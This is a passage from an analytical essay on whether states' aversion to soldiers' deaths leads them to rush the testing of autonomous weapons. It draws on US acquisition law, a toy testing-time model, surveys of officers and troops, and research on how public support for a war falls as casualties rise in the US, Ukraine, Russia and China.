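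Other scholars question the theory itself. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake points out that the underlying economic model, in which poorer voters use their majority to tax the rich, has found little support in other areas of policy. Elizabeth Saunders objects that most voters pay little attention to foreign affairs and take their cues from leaders, so it is hard to show that they demanded the equipment. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* reports support for the theory from opinion surveys in several democracies, but Saunders's objection applies to surveys too, because leaders may have shaped the opinions of the people surveyed.

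The hurry view can hold despite this objection, even if voters don't demand untested robots. It is enough if voters punish a government for dead soldiers and don't notice when it cuts a trial short, because officials will then see the political danger of delay more clearly than the danger of haste.

In his contribution to the roundtable, Christopher Coyne recounts how Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep a version of its Global Hawk drone in production and use, despite operating flaws and advice from within the Air Force to drop it. This case fits the view less easily, since it shows that a state can keep a flawed drone for reasons that have little to do with casualties.

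Under American law, the risk of combat casualties can justify waiving testing rules to field equipment faster. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, as amended to December 2024, apply when the defense secretary or the deputy finds that the military urgently needs something to fix a deficiency that has caused combat casualties or is likely to. A senior official may then waive laws and regulations on testing, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. Testers must still make an operational assessment and report shortcomings to the official deciding on deployment, but the law bars the procedures from requiring that official to treat a shortcoming as decisive. An earlier version of the law, reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, applied only if the deficiency had already resulted in "combat fatalities", so Congress has since broadened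 the conditions for using the procedures.

This is good evidence that American lawmakers see soldiers' deaths as a reason to shorten testing. It is weaker evidence that casualty aversion is the main reason for haste, because the same procedures also cover threats to a mission and damage from cyberattacks. The ordinary route is also meant for proven technology that needs little development. Few new autonomous weapons fit that description, although the law allows exceptions and provides a second route for rapid prototypes.

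### Where the danger goes

Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't necessarily remove the danger to a state's people. An enemy usually wins by making the war too painful to continue. Gartzke cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw. Destroying replaceable machines may not hurt enough, so he expects enemies to turn to civilians, leaders and allies once there are few soldiers left to attack.

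Gartzke also expects wars to become more frequent, because leaders will need less political support to start them. He thinks they will be less decisive too, partly because a state risking only machines has trouble proving how much it cares about winning. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* partly disagrees, arguing that a state much stronger than its opponent can use autonomous weapons to make its threats credible. It predicts that the weapons will have little effect on how crises unfold between roughly equal states.

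If Gartzke is right, loss-averse states have less reason to hurry than it seems. Some of the soldiers whom early fielding appears to save would never have been in danger, because the government would have stayed out of the war without robots. Robots would save others, but lead to attacks on civilians at home. A government would subtract both effects from the benefit of early fielding if it looked far enough ahead, but not if it considered only this month's casualties.

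The Allied bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War is Gartzke's most troubling precedent. Britain and the United States wanted to avoid the losses of trench warfare, so they invested in bombers that they hoped would hit military targets precisely. Under wartime conditions, crews could hardly ever do so. The Allies kept bombing, partly because they still wanted to avoid another trench war, and moved to mass raids on cities that killed very large numbers of German and Japanese civilians. They also wanted revenge and needed to win, so the case shows what can happen when a casualty-averse state's technology disappoints, but not how often it will happen.

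Gartzke acknowledges that nobody has fought a war without human combatants. These predictions rest on theory and analogy.

### The price of a month of testing

The effect of casualty aversion on testing depends on several quantities at once, and a small calculation helps to keep them apart. It comes from none of the works above, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a state tests a weapon for *t* months and then fields it. The total cost is

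(*VL* + *A*)*t* + *WN* exp(−*kt*).

The first part is the harm from waiting. *L* is the number of soldiers who die each month because the weapon isn't there to replace them, and *V* is the weight the government puts on each of those deaths. *A* is the monthly strategic harm from delay, such as lost territory. The second part is the harm from failures after fielding. An untested weapon would kill *N* people by mistake over its life, the government puts weight *W* on each of those deaths, and testing reduces their number at rate *k*. With *k* = 0.2, each month of testing removes about 18% of the remaining deaths.

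The state should stop testing when another month would cost as much as it saves. That gives

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*kWN*/(*VL* + *A*)],

or no testing at all if the result is negative. The table uses *k* = 0.2, *N* = 200 and *L* = 10.

| Who dies in failures, and what delay costs | *V* | Best testing time (months) | Soldiers lost while waiting | Deaths from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers, weighted equally (*W* = *V*, *A* = 0) | any | 6.9 | 69 | 50 |
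| Civilians (*W* = 1, *A* = 0) | 1 | 6.9 | 69 | 50 |
| Civilians (*W* = 1, *A* = 0) | 2 | 3.5 | 35 | 100 |
| Own soldiers, weighted double (*W* = 2*V*, *A* = 0) | any | 10.4 | 104 | 25 |
| Own soldiers, weighted equally, costly delay (*W* = *V*, *A* = 30) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Own soldiers, weighted equally, costly delay (*W* = *V*, *A* = 30) | 3 | 3.5 | 35 | 100 |

In the first row, failures kill the state's own soldiers, and the government minds those deaths exactly as much as deaths from enemy fire. Its aversion to casualties then makes no difference, because doubling *V* doubles both the harm from waiting and the harm from failure, and the best time stays at 6.9 months. The government is minimising the number of its soldiers who die, and the lowest total it can reach is 119.

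The hurry view is right when failures kill people whose deaths the government weighs separately, such as foreign civilians. With *W* fixed at 1, raising *V* from 1 to 2 halves the testing time, which leads to about 35 fewer soldier deaths and 50 more civilian deaths. At *V* = 4, the state doesn't test at all. It is realistic for *V* to exceed *W*, because research cited by Sauer and Schörnig finds that democracies value their own soldiers' lives more than those of enemy civilians.

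A government may also find it harder to defend a soldier's death when its own machine caused it. Experiments on how people judge deaths caused by machines are relevant to whether it should expect this difficulty. If the government counts each such death as equal to two deaths caused by the enemy, it tests for 10.4 months, and 129 soldiers die in total, ten more than necessary.

When delay does great strategic harm, the state that tolerates losses better tests less. For a government with *V* = 1, an *A* of 30 is as bad as losing 30 more soldiers a month, and that government fields the weapon untested. A government with *V* = 3 tests for 3.5 months, because it minds friendly-fire deaths three times as much while the strategic harm is the same. This agrees with Scharre's expectation that states which care less about safety will test less. The tolerant state hurries here whatever its rival does,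 though its haste might still alarm that rival.

Casualty aversion can therefore lengthen testing, shorten it or leave it unchanged. Real weapons may kill both soldiers and civilians by mistake. If testing reduces both kinds of death at the same rate, the formula implies that greater aversion to soldiers' deaths lengthens testing when those deaths are a larger share of the harm from failure than of the harm from waiting, and shortens it when they are a smaller share. A casualty-averse army would thus have reason to rush a long-range drone that searches for targets in enemy towns, and to spend longer testing a robotic gun that moves among its own infantry.

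The calculation assumes the government knows *N* and *k*, but armies learn how dangerous a weapon is largely through trials. It also assumes that testing removes risk at a steady rate, which rarely happens. Engineers may learn nothing for five months and then find the one fault that matters. Finally, the calculation requires the state to choose a single date, which rules out fielding the weapon in stages.

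It also treats *V* and *L* as unrelated. Governments that dread casualties tend to keep their soldiers away from danger, by bombing from high altitude or relying on local allies, so they have fewer soldiers to save by hurrying. Suppose a government is twice as averse to losses as another (*V* = 2) but has halved the number of soldiers at risk (*L* = 5). Its losses from waiting, weighted by its aversion, are the same as the other's. If failures kill civilians, it tests for the same 6.9 months, but if they kill its own soldiers, it tests for 10.4. In peacetime *L* is close to zero, and the deaths that are supposed to make a loss-averse state hurry are only predicted.

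Finally, *A*, the strategic harm from each month of delay, is fixed in the formula, but a rival can raise it by fielding first or by advancing at the front. Even the government with *V* = 3, which would test for 6.9 months if *A* were zero, does no testing once *A* reaches 90 a month.

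## The view that usefulness, threat and institutions decide how much is tested

In that calculation, aversion to casualties sometimes did not change the testing time, and a large enough strategic harm from delay could outweigh that aversion. If most real decisions are like this, the amount of testing would depend little on attitudes to casualties and mostly on whether commanders can use the weapon, how threatened the state feels, and who has the power to hold a program back.

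### Why a military would test anyway

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the basic reason for testing: "militaries want their systems to work". Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well, so even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to look for the flaws. Militaries do tolerate computer networks they know are insecure. Horowitz replies that such a network works well until someone hacks it, while an algorithm can also fail because its training data were poor or because someone used it for the wrong job. He adds that the fear of being unable to validate AI fully is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

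None of this depends on a country's tolerance for casualties. Even a general who would accept heavy losses to take a hill wants a weapon that helps to take it.

But Horowitz is writing about nuclear forces, where a mistake could start a nuclear war and leaders badly want to stay in control. He thinks trust matters much more there than for ordinary weapons, so the argument is weaker for a small attack drone. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and Horowitz concedes that Russia is "a large caveat" to his expectation that states will avoid such systems.

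Horowitz explains the exception by the threat a state faces. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using unreliable automation, but a state that fears losing its arsenal might. By this logic, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States does, and Russia's interest could follow from its weakness in conventional forces. Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. Evidence from Russia alone can't answer it, because Scharre also counts Russia among the states that care less about safety, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

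An army that wants a reliable weapon may still stop testing early because it wrongly thinks it already has one. This can happen in the first of three stages that Horowitz describes in the life of a new technology, when users trust it too much. In 2003, for example, false confidence in the ability of the American Patriot missile system to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. Later, users may trust an improved technology too little, as Union generals did with repeating rifles in the American Civil War. With experience, their expectations come to match reality. The stages are a conceptual sketch, and Horowitz doesn't estimate how long each lasts.

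He expects the most danger when a technology is good enough to excite people but still has serious faults. If progress is very slow, militaries will probably wait, and if it is very fast, engineers may fix the faults first. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes an earlier talk in which he concentrated on two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the loss of human control. A self-interested commander has reason to want such a weapon for its speed but to distrust it for the loss of control.

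### Cheap machines and other people's lives

A military has a self-interested reason to prevent failures that hurt it. But a drone that kills a family by mistake may not affect the operation at all, unless the army loses an ally or a base because of the deaths, as Senator Gallego warned it could.

There is some evidence that officers care about civilian deaths anyway. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and he reports the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer read nine invented scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The scenarios varied at random in the technology's precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 at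 the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest, and civilian deaths affected trust more than soldiers saved did.

So the description of commanders as selfish is partly exaggerated, at least for officers at American war colleges. But the officers' concern had limits, since one would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. The survey also measured trust in a technology whose results the officers already knew, while a commander deciding whether to cut a trial short doesn't know them.

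Trust in the technology was about the same whether the other country that had adopted it was an ally or a rival such as China. This counts against a crude version of the race argument, in which a rival's adoption makes the technology look better. It doesn't refute Scharre, because an army might field a weapon it distrusts for fear of being without one.

An army also has less selfish reason to test a weapon that is cheap and operates far from its own people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a barely tested drone hits its target half the time and has a 1% chance of attacking something it shouldn't. Sending four drones gives a 94% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94), but it also raises the chance of at least one attack on the wrong thing from 1% to nearly 4%. If drones cost little, buying more of them may be easier than running months of trials to improve each one. A commander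 will want more testing if the drones could attack his own infantry, but he has less reason to want it if the likely mistake is hitting a farmhouse thirty kilometres behind enemy lines, which he may never hear about.

The 94% figure holds only if the drones fail independently. Drones with the same software may fail together, so even a selfish commander has a reason to test them against enemy tricks. He has much less reason to test whether they can tell a tractor from a troop carrier. Self-interest may therefore affect what a military tests for as much as how long it tests.

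### When troops won't rely on a weapon

Soldiers can limit a weapon's use by not requesting it. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) discuss their survey of about 450 Americans who help direct air strikes from the ground. The respondents were joint terminal attack controllers, who guide aircraft onto targets near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who supply targeting information. They came from all the services and were recruited through referrals from other respondents. From 2014 to early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked them mainly whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations.

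*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a figure from the researchers' original article: 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the troops on the ground faced high risk. The share was almost 90% when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers preferred one crewed A-10, an attack plane that ground troops love, to ten remotely piloted A-10s.

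Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not find the point at which confidence leads to trust. Respondents who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, or who had directed armed drones in combat, did not differ significantly from the rest. On average, drones made up 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Those with a higher share leaned slightly more towards drones, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.308). Support for drones was twice as high among respondents who had more contact than usual with drone crews, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.115).

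Askonas and Howard think the answers mostly reflect unfamiliarity. Howard had directed air strikes in Iraq. Outside special operations, few controllers could have worked with armed drones before about 2010. Askonas and Howard also point out that drones had one documented friendly-fire incident against American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, though they admit the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. They think the A-10 question tested affection for a familiar plane, and they compare it to asking a cavalryman in 1913 about motor cars.

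In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, a group of drone pilots and other officers objected that troops' behaviour contradicted the survey (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They reported that during the fight against Islamic State, more than 70% of Reaper drone strikes in the Libyan city of Sirte were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk of injury. Some landed within 25 metres of those troops. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, they wrote, demand for drones was endless even though other aircraft were available. They also criticised the sample, because it included fires observers, who aren't qualified to control strikes, and because people tend to refer researchers to others who think as they do.

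These critics had a stake in the aircraft they flew, and heavy use of drones doesn't prove that troops preferred them. Still, what troops ask for under fire is better evidence of trust than their answers to a questionnaire. The survey closed before most of these battles, so troops may have distrusted drones in 2014 and relied on them by 2017.

The more useful disagreement is about why troops hesitate to trust drones. Macdonald and Schneider's original article held that building better drones would not solve the problem. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepts that a drone pilot sees the battlefield as if through a soda straw, but argues that better drones can solve many of the troops' concerns. If troops distrust drones because they perform poorly, a military has a reason to find and fix faults. If troops want a human overhead who shares their danger, testing will not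 satisfy them.

Either way, the troops' reluctance came late. From September 2001, Predator crews received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews did, according to Anderson and colleagues, who think this may help to explain any early distrust. The Air Force used the Predator throughout. Troops who don't trust a weapon can limit how it is used, but by then it is already in service. They may not have that power over an autonomous drone that searches for targets far beyond the front, because nobody on the ground needs to call for it. The survey also covered only drones with human pilots.

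In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. Some advisers were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. The description of the testing had practically no effect on young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task in 2022.

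This suggests that testing makes soldiers more willing to use a system, which gives an army another selfish reason to test. But the cadets were responding only to the description "extensively tested". The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the advisers described that way were no more accurate than the others. An army could get the same effect, for a while, by telling its soldiers it had tested a weapon thoroughly, even if it had not.

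### Rulers who distrust their soldiers

Fear of a coup, like concern about casualties, can be a reason to want fewer soldiers. Horowitz explains that many autocrats have this fear, and promote officers for loyalty over ability or set up several armed forces to balance one another. A fighter squadron needs pilots who could turn their weapons on the regime. With robots, a few loyalists in a central command post could run a much larger force. Autocrats may at first dislike giving power to machines, but Horowitz expects their distrust of people to push them towards AI in the end. He thinks the pull towards central control is even stronger in Leninist regimes such as China, which tend not to balance one force against another. Democracies, by contrast, regularly describe their trained, professional soldiers as the key to their success.

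Horowitz had raised the comparison a decade earlier. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) warns that looking only at wealthy democracies may miss important trends, and its full title lists the armed group ISIS alongside democracies and autocracies. An armed group would probably test the least of the three, since it is unlikely to have a test range or outside oversight and may have to try out a weapon by using it.

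So an autocrat who doesn't care how many soldiers die may want autonomous weapons as much as a democracy that cares a great deal. The effect on testing is less clear. A ruler who wants machines because they obey has a strong reason to check that they do, but officers who owe their jobs to loyalty may not want to report that a weapon the ruler favours failed a trial. Horowitz predicts that autocracies may take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, but he does not compare how much different regimes test. If autocracies turned out to test less, it would be hard to say whether the desire for control or indifference to casualties was the cause, because people tend to attribute both to the same governments.

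China's leaders have shown some concern for keeping AI under control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover conventional weapons, which will include most autonomous systems. Some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", which Paul Scharre described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as the point at which war becomes too fast for human control and machines make the decisions. Scharre thinks this could take several decades. A military that expects it might try to keep people in charge for as long as possible, or might prepare to fight without them. Either choice would be a response to the speed of war and would have little to do with the military's tolerance for casualties.

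### Rules that change slowly

Laws and independent offices can sustain testing even when a government wants to field a weapon quickly. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, which is hard to do without evidence of how the weapon behaves. The US Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, and major weapons programs generally cannot legally enter full production until they finish their operational tests.

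Such rules tend to outlast the people who made them. Directive 3000.09 kept its two rounds of senior review from 2012 through its 2023 revision, under three presidents with different ideas about war. Officers may also welcome outside control. In Lushenko's survey, trust was about 0.09 higher when an international body regulated the technology than when nobody did, and it was almost as high under American regulation. Lushenko suggests that approval from political authorities may help shield commanders from blame.

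These rules set a minimum, but they leave large gaps. The Osprey program skipped most of its tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect even though the independent testing office already existed. The rule on full production applies mainly to expensive programs, so a cheap drone bought in batches may escape it. Governments can also weaken the testers, as the United States did when it cut their office's staff in 2025, and the June 2026 order to rewrite the directive shows that a president can reopen even a long-standing rule. Horowitz expects that political leaders may sometimes want AI sooner than their cautious militaries do. Military officers may then be the main restraint on haste, and those leaders can replace them.

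Institutions are not fully separate from casualties either. American procedures for urgent purchases make combat casualties one of the grounds for waiving testing rules. To show that casualties matter little, one would have to find states with similar rules and enemies that react differently to soldiers' deaths but still test about the same amount, and the American procedures make the United States difficult to use in that comparison.

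## Whether publics differ in the deaths they accept, and whether leaders respond

Comparing states whose publics react differently to soldiers' deaths requires knowing how strongly any public reacts. Most of the research is about Americans, because the United States has fought several long wars while pollsters regularly asked people about them.

### How support falls as casualties rise

The political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support for both began high and fell with the logarithm of American casualties, along nearly the same curve. The blogger Miller (2007) quotes the passage of Mueller's book *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that gives the slope: each time casualties rose tenfold, support dropped by about 15 percentage points. If *C* is the running total of casualties, then roughly

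support = *a* − 15 log₁₀ *C*,

where *a* depends on the war. Going from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 costs 15 points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. Any doubling costs about 4.5 points.

Under this rule, each casualty lowers support less than the one before. Another 100 casualties lower it by about 0.6 of a point when the total is 1,000, but by less than 0.1 when the total is 10,000. The calculation of testing times above gave each soldier's death a constant weight, *V*. For a government that believed Mueller and cared only about polls, *V* would be very high at the start of a war and then shrink. Such a government would most want to replace soldiers with machines in the first weeks, so it would have to test the machines, or choose not to, in peacetime.

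However, because a running total can only go up, anything else that wears down support over time, such as boredom or rising taxes, can look like an effect of the total. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, agree with Mueller that human losses affect support but think the logged national total is an incomplete measure, because recent casualties have a separate effect. The disagreement matters most when fighting flares up late in a war. If a country has already suffered 10,000 casualties and a bad month adds 500, Mueller's formula predicts that support will fall by only 0.3 of a point. If people react to recent losses, the drop could be much larger, and so could the pressure to field weapons that would spare soldiers.

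In a later study of the same two wars, Gartner and Segura (2021) found that casualties broken down by date and hometown explained public opinion better than the national total did. Local deaths also affect politicians. *Responding to War on Capitol Hill* analyses more than 7,500 speeches about Iraq in the US House of Representatives. Party largely determined a member's overall position, but deaths from the member's own district led both Republicans and Democrats to criticise the war more.

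It is less certain whether voters then remove leaders from office. Gartner, in UC Davis' *War casualties and presidential election*, argues that support for elected leaders falls both with recent casualties and when casualties are trending upward. But *War and Politics* (2019), in its review of earlier research, calls the evidence on elections inconclusive. Some studies find that costly wars hurt leaders at the polls, while others find that deaths can increase support because people don't want the dead to have died in vain.

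### Expected success and political cues

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans fear defeat more than casualties. They related President Bush's approval ratings to the logarithm of American deaths in Iraq between 2003 and the election of November 2004, controlling for influences such as the economy and letting the effect of deaths differ between three phases of the war. Approval rose during the invasion despite the deaths, then fell as deaths mounted during the occupation. After the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval stayed around 50%. The researchers conclude that deaths reduce support when people doubt that the war will succeed, but have little effect when people expect to win. But the last phase was also the final stretch of an election campaign, which may have steadied Bush's ratings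 for other reasons.

Louis Klarevas challenged Gelpi and Reifler in an exchange of letters (Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler, in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*). In June 2006 about 55% of Americans still expected the United States to succeed in Iraq, yet about 60% disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Gelpi and Reifler replied that their claim was about change. Optimism had fallen by 10 points since October 2004, and disapproval had risen by 10.

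Over the same period, however, American deaths had multiplied by two and a half. Mueller's slope predicts a drop of 6 points from that increase alone, so both explanations fit the figures fairly well. Gelpi and Reifler admit that such trends can't show which explanation is right. Their better evidence is a statistical analysis extended into the summer of 2005. Deaths had no effect on approval until shortly after the Iraqi elections of January 2005, and began to erode it again that spring, when the war was going badly.

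The letters also show how hard it is to state a public's tolerance as a number. Before the war, Feaver and Gelpi asked Americans how many deaths would be acceptable in a mission to stop Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The mean answer was about 30,000, sixty times the median of 500, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The most common answer was 100, and only 46% of respondents would accept more than 500 deaths. Officials could therefore judge the public's tolerance very differently depending on whether they saw the mean or the median.

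People may also revise their limits as a war goes on. In October 2003, when about 300 Americans had died in Iraq, 15% of respondents would accept no more deaths. By February 2004, when more than 500 had died, the figure was 23%. But tolerance seemed to rise between June and October 2004, as the total passed 1,000 amid heavy news coverage. According to Gelpi and Reifler, in June 44% would accept at least 1,000 deaths, and in October 53% would accept at least 1,500. Klarevas noted that the October answers, as first published, added up to 104%, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

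Klarevas thinks people decide what a war is worth by asking what it is for. Within the United States alone, tolerance for casualties has varied from war to war. Americans tolerated hundreds of thousands of casualties in the Second World War and, in his judgement, no more than a few dozen in Somalia. Support for the Iraq war fell much faster per casualty than support for the wars in Korea or Vietnam.

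Adam Berinsky doubts that ordinary people weigh a war's costs and benefits. As Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* summarises his 2007 article, many citizens don't know the most basic facts about a war, but they know where the politicians they trust stand. After Pearl Harbor, leaders of both American parties backed the war, and the public kept supporting it despite terrible losses. Over Iraq, leaders split along party lines, and so did the public. Battlefield events still affect public opinion, but mainly through politicians' judgments of them.

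Berinsky's account fits the Second World War well, but it fits evidence from Afghanistan less well. *Losing on the Home Front* studies countries that contributed troops to the NATO-led force there. Deaths increased news coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal. Deaths around the time of a major sporting match received less coverage and increased that demand much less. The sporting calendar doesn't change how politicians judge a war, so people seem to react directly to news of the deaths. Still, when there is less coverage, people also hear less from critics of the war.

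If news matters this much, a government can influence the public's tolerance for deaths without reducing them. American journalists have often made this easier by playing down the human costs of war. Althaus et al. (2014) compared coverage of five American wars and found that this tendency changed little over a century, even though the wars differed greatly in scale and censorship.

The answer to this dispute affects what a casualty-averse government should want from a weapon. If expected success protects support, the government needs weapons that help it win, even if they save few soldiers. Casualty aversion would then give it much the same reason to test as any military has, because a conspicuous failure could make people doubt the war as well as kill soldiers. If political cues matter most, a failure's effect on public support depends on whether the opposition makes an issue of it.

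### Do democracies lose fewer soldiers?

Comparing countries is harder because few have been polled through a long war, so researchers have often compared death tolls instead. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, trace the prevailing theory to Immanuel Kant, who thought leaders who answer to their citizens would be less likely to risk soldiers' lives. But they also note that attitudes to the human costs of war appear to vary considerably, and their experiments compare three democracies: the United States, Britain and Israel.

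In *Bear Any Burden?*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010) support Kant's idea. They analysed deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer. They attribute this to the pressure that accountability puts on leaders.

The other large comparison finds that the way a state recruits matters more. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, examined wars between states from 1815 to 2001, counting each country once per war. Of the 286 armies whose recruitment they could classify, only 52 consisted of volunteers. The largest groups in their simple comparison had these average casualties:

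| Army | Cases | Average casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, democracy that started the war | 19 | 1,290 |
| Conscripts, democracy that started the war | 23 | 15,014 |
| Conscripts, autocracy that started the war | 43 | 99,545 |
| Conscripts, democracy that was attacked | 26 | 114,043 |
| Conscripts, autocracy that was attacked | 38 | 378,815 |

These averages mix small wars with world wars. The first statistical model accounts for the length of a war and separates out the world wars. In that model, conscript armies suffered about 2.3 times as many casualties as volunteer armies, and regime type had no significant effect on its own. Volunteer armies suffered especially few casualties in democracies, but that result comes from more complicated models with few cases in some groups.

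Horowitz and his co-authors explain the effect of conscription by what soldiers cost. A state has to pay volunteers enough to accept the risk, so it trains them well and is reluctant to waste them, whereas it can replace conscripts cheaply. They reject Joseph Vasquez's earlier argument that democracies take more care of conscripts, whose families include powerful people. Causation could also run the other way, since governments may turn to conscription because they expect heavy losses. The researchers found that in 98% of cases the system was the same as in the year before the war, which makes this a less likely explanation for most wars, though Britain did introduce conscription during the First World War.

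Horowitz and colleagues find that much of democracies' apparent caution about casualties disappears when their survival is at stake, and that they then accept losses more like autocracies, although the key estimate is significant only at the 10% level. They also predict that attacked democracies with conscript armies lose more soldiers than similar autocracies, about 156,000 against 37,000, when the most extreme cases are left out. With those cases included, the order reverses, to about 215,000 for democracies and 299,000 for autocracies.

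Deaths are also an imperfect measure of what a public will accept. The Netherlands and Belgium suffered heavy losses in 1940 because German forces overwhelmed them, so those losses are weak evidence of how many deaths the Dutch or Belgians would have accepted. An army with good surgeons and strong allies may lose few soldiers even if its government doesn't care how many die. Horowitz and his co-authors acknowledge that they could not measure casualty aversion directly.

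### What Ukrainians would accept

For *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024) surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, when their country was fighting for its survival against Russia's invasion. They showed respondents pairs of invented strategies for continuing the war and asked which they preferred. The strategies varied at random in their likely political outcome, the territory Ukraine would give up, the number of soldiers and civilians who would die, and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Randomising these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

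Respondents rejected political and territorial concessions regardless of how many lives would be lost. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, 79% opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv. Earlier surveys in Western countries had suggested that people weigh deaths against benefits, but those surveys were mostly about interventions abroad.

The same researchers repeated the study between December 2024 and January 2025, after about 80,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*). They interviewed 2,580 people. Half saw the original choices, in which 6,000 to 24,000 soldiers would die over three months. The rest saw a harsher version, in which 40,000 to 160,000 soldiers would die over a year and the nuclear risk was as high as 45%. Overall, the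 two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results.

Opposition to a Russian-controlled government was as firm as before. Resistance to neutrality and to giving up territory had weakened somewhat, but losing territory still reduced support for a strategy more than the highest number of deaths did. Respondents more affected by the war were more willing to make concessions, but there was no evidence that opinion had shifted more in places with more violence.

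These answers are a limited measure of tolerance because each strategy came with a likely outcome, so people were weighing deaths against a result they had some reason to expect. In a real war they can't be sure that the deaths will achieve anything. The share of Ukrainians who believed their country would win had fallen from 97% at the start of the invasion to 88% by the end of 2024, according to a poll the researchers cite. Accepting a national death toll is also different from being willing to join the infantry, and Ukraine has struggled to find enough soldiers. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who elect their leaders will tolerate few deaths. If Ukraine fields weapons early, public refusal to accept casualties is unlikely to be a reason, although a shortage of soldiers may be.

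### Russia, China and the limits of polling

Russia has suffered far more casualties than most researchers would have expected a modern state to bear. One Decision's *A toll without precedent since 1945* reports that by spring 2026 estimates had converged on about 1.2 million killed, wounded and missing, with *The Economist* giving a range of 1.1 to 1.5 million. If Russians had reacted as Americans did in Korea and Vietnam, support for the war would have fallen 46 points as casualties rose from 1,000 to 1.2 million. A majority would then have still supported the war only if more than 96% had supported it at the start. Russian polls nevertheless reported majority support for years.

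One possible explanation is that Russians accept more deaths. Polls are weak evidence for this, because "discrediting" the armed forces has been illegal in Russia since March 2022, and opponents of the war may lie to an interviewer or refuse to take part. Researchers can reduce lying with a list experiment. They ask people in one random group how many statements on a list they agree with, and give another random group the same list plus a statement supporting the war. Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives an estimate of support for the war. But a list experiment can't measure the views of people who refuse to take part, or show what people would think if they could read uncensored reports of the losses.

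The Russian state has also reduced the number of families it must persuade to accept losses, by recruiting prisoners and offering signing bonuses that are large compared with wages in poorer regions. A mother in Moscow may be as unwilling to lose a son as a mother in Chicago, yet stay quiet because the men who die are strangers who signed a contract. If so, the government can act as though the public were especially tolerant of losses even though it isn't.

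Russia fits poorly with the theory that relying on volunteers makes a state careful with soldiers' lives. Many of its soldiers are volunteers in the sense that they enlisted for money, but commanders have sacrificed them freely. Paying for soldiers may restrain a government only while recruits are scarce or painfully expensive. If bonuses keep rising, even a ruler indifferent to the deaths will have a financial reason to prefer machines.

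Evidence about China is weaker still. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so there is no modern record of how its public responds to mounting deaths. In surveys about an imagined war, respondents have to guess their own reaction and may fear giving the wrong answer. Decades of small families could make parents less willing to lose a child, but nationalism could outweigh that over an issue such as Taiwan. People who call China loss-tolerant are mostly inferring it from the regime. Horowitz and colleagues found that regime type alone did not significantly predict casualties, which is a reason to distrust that inference.

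### Whose deaths count

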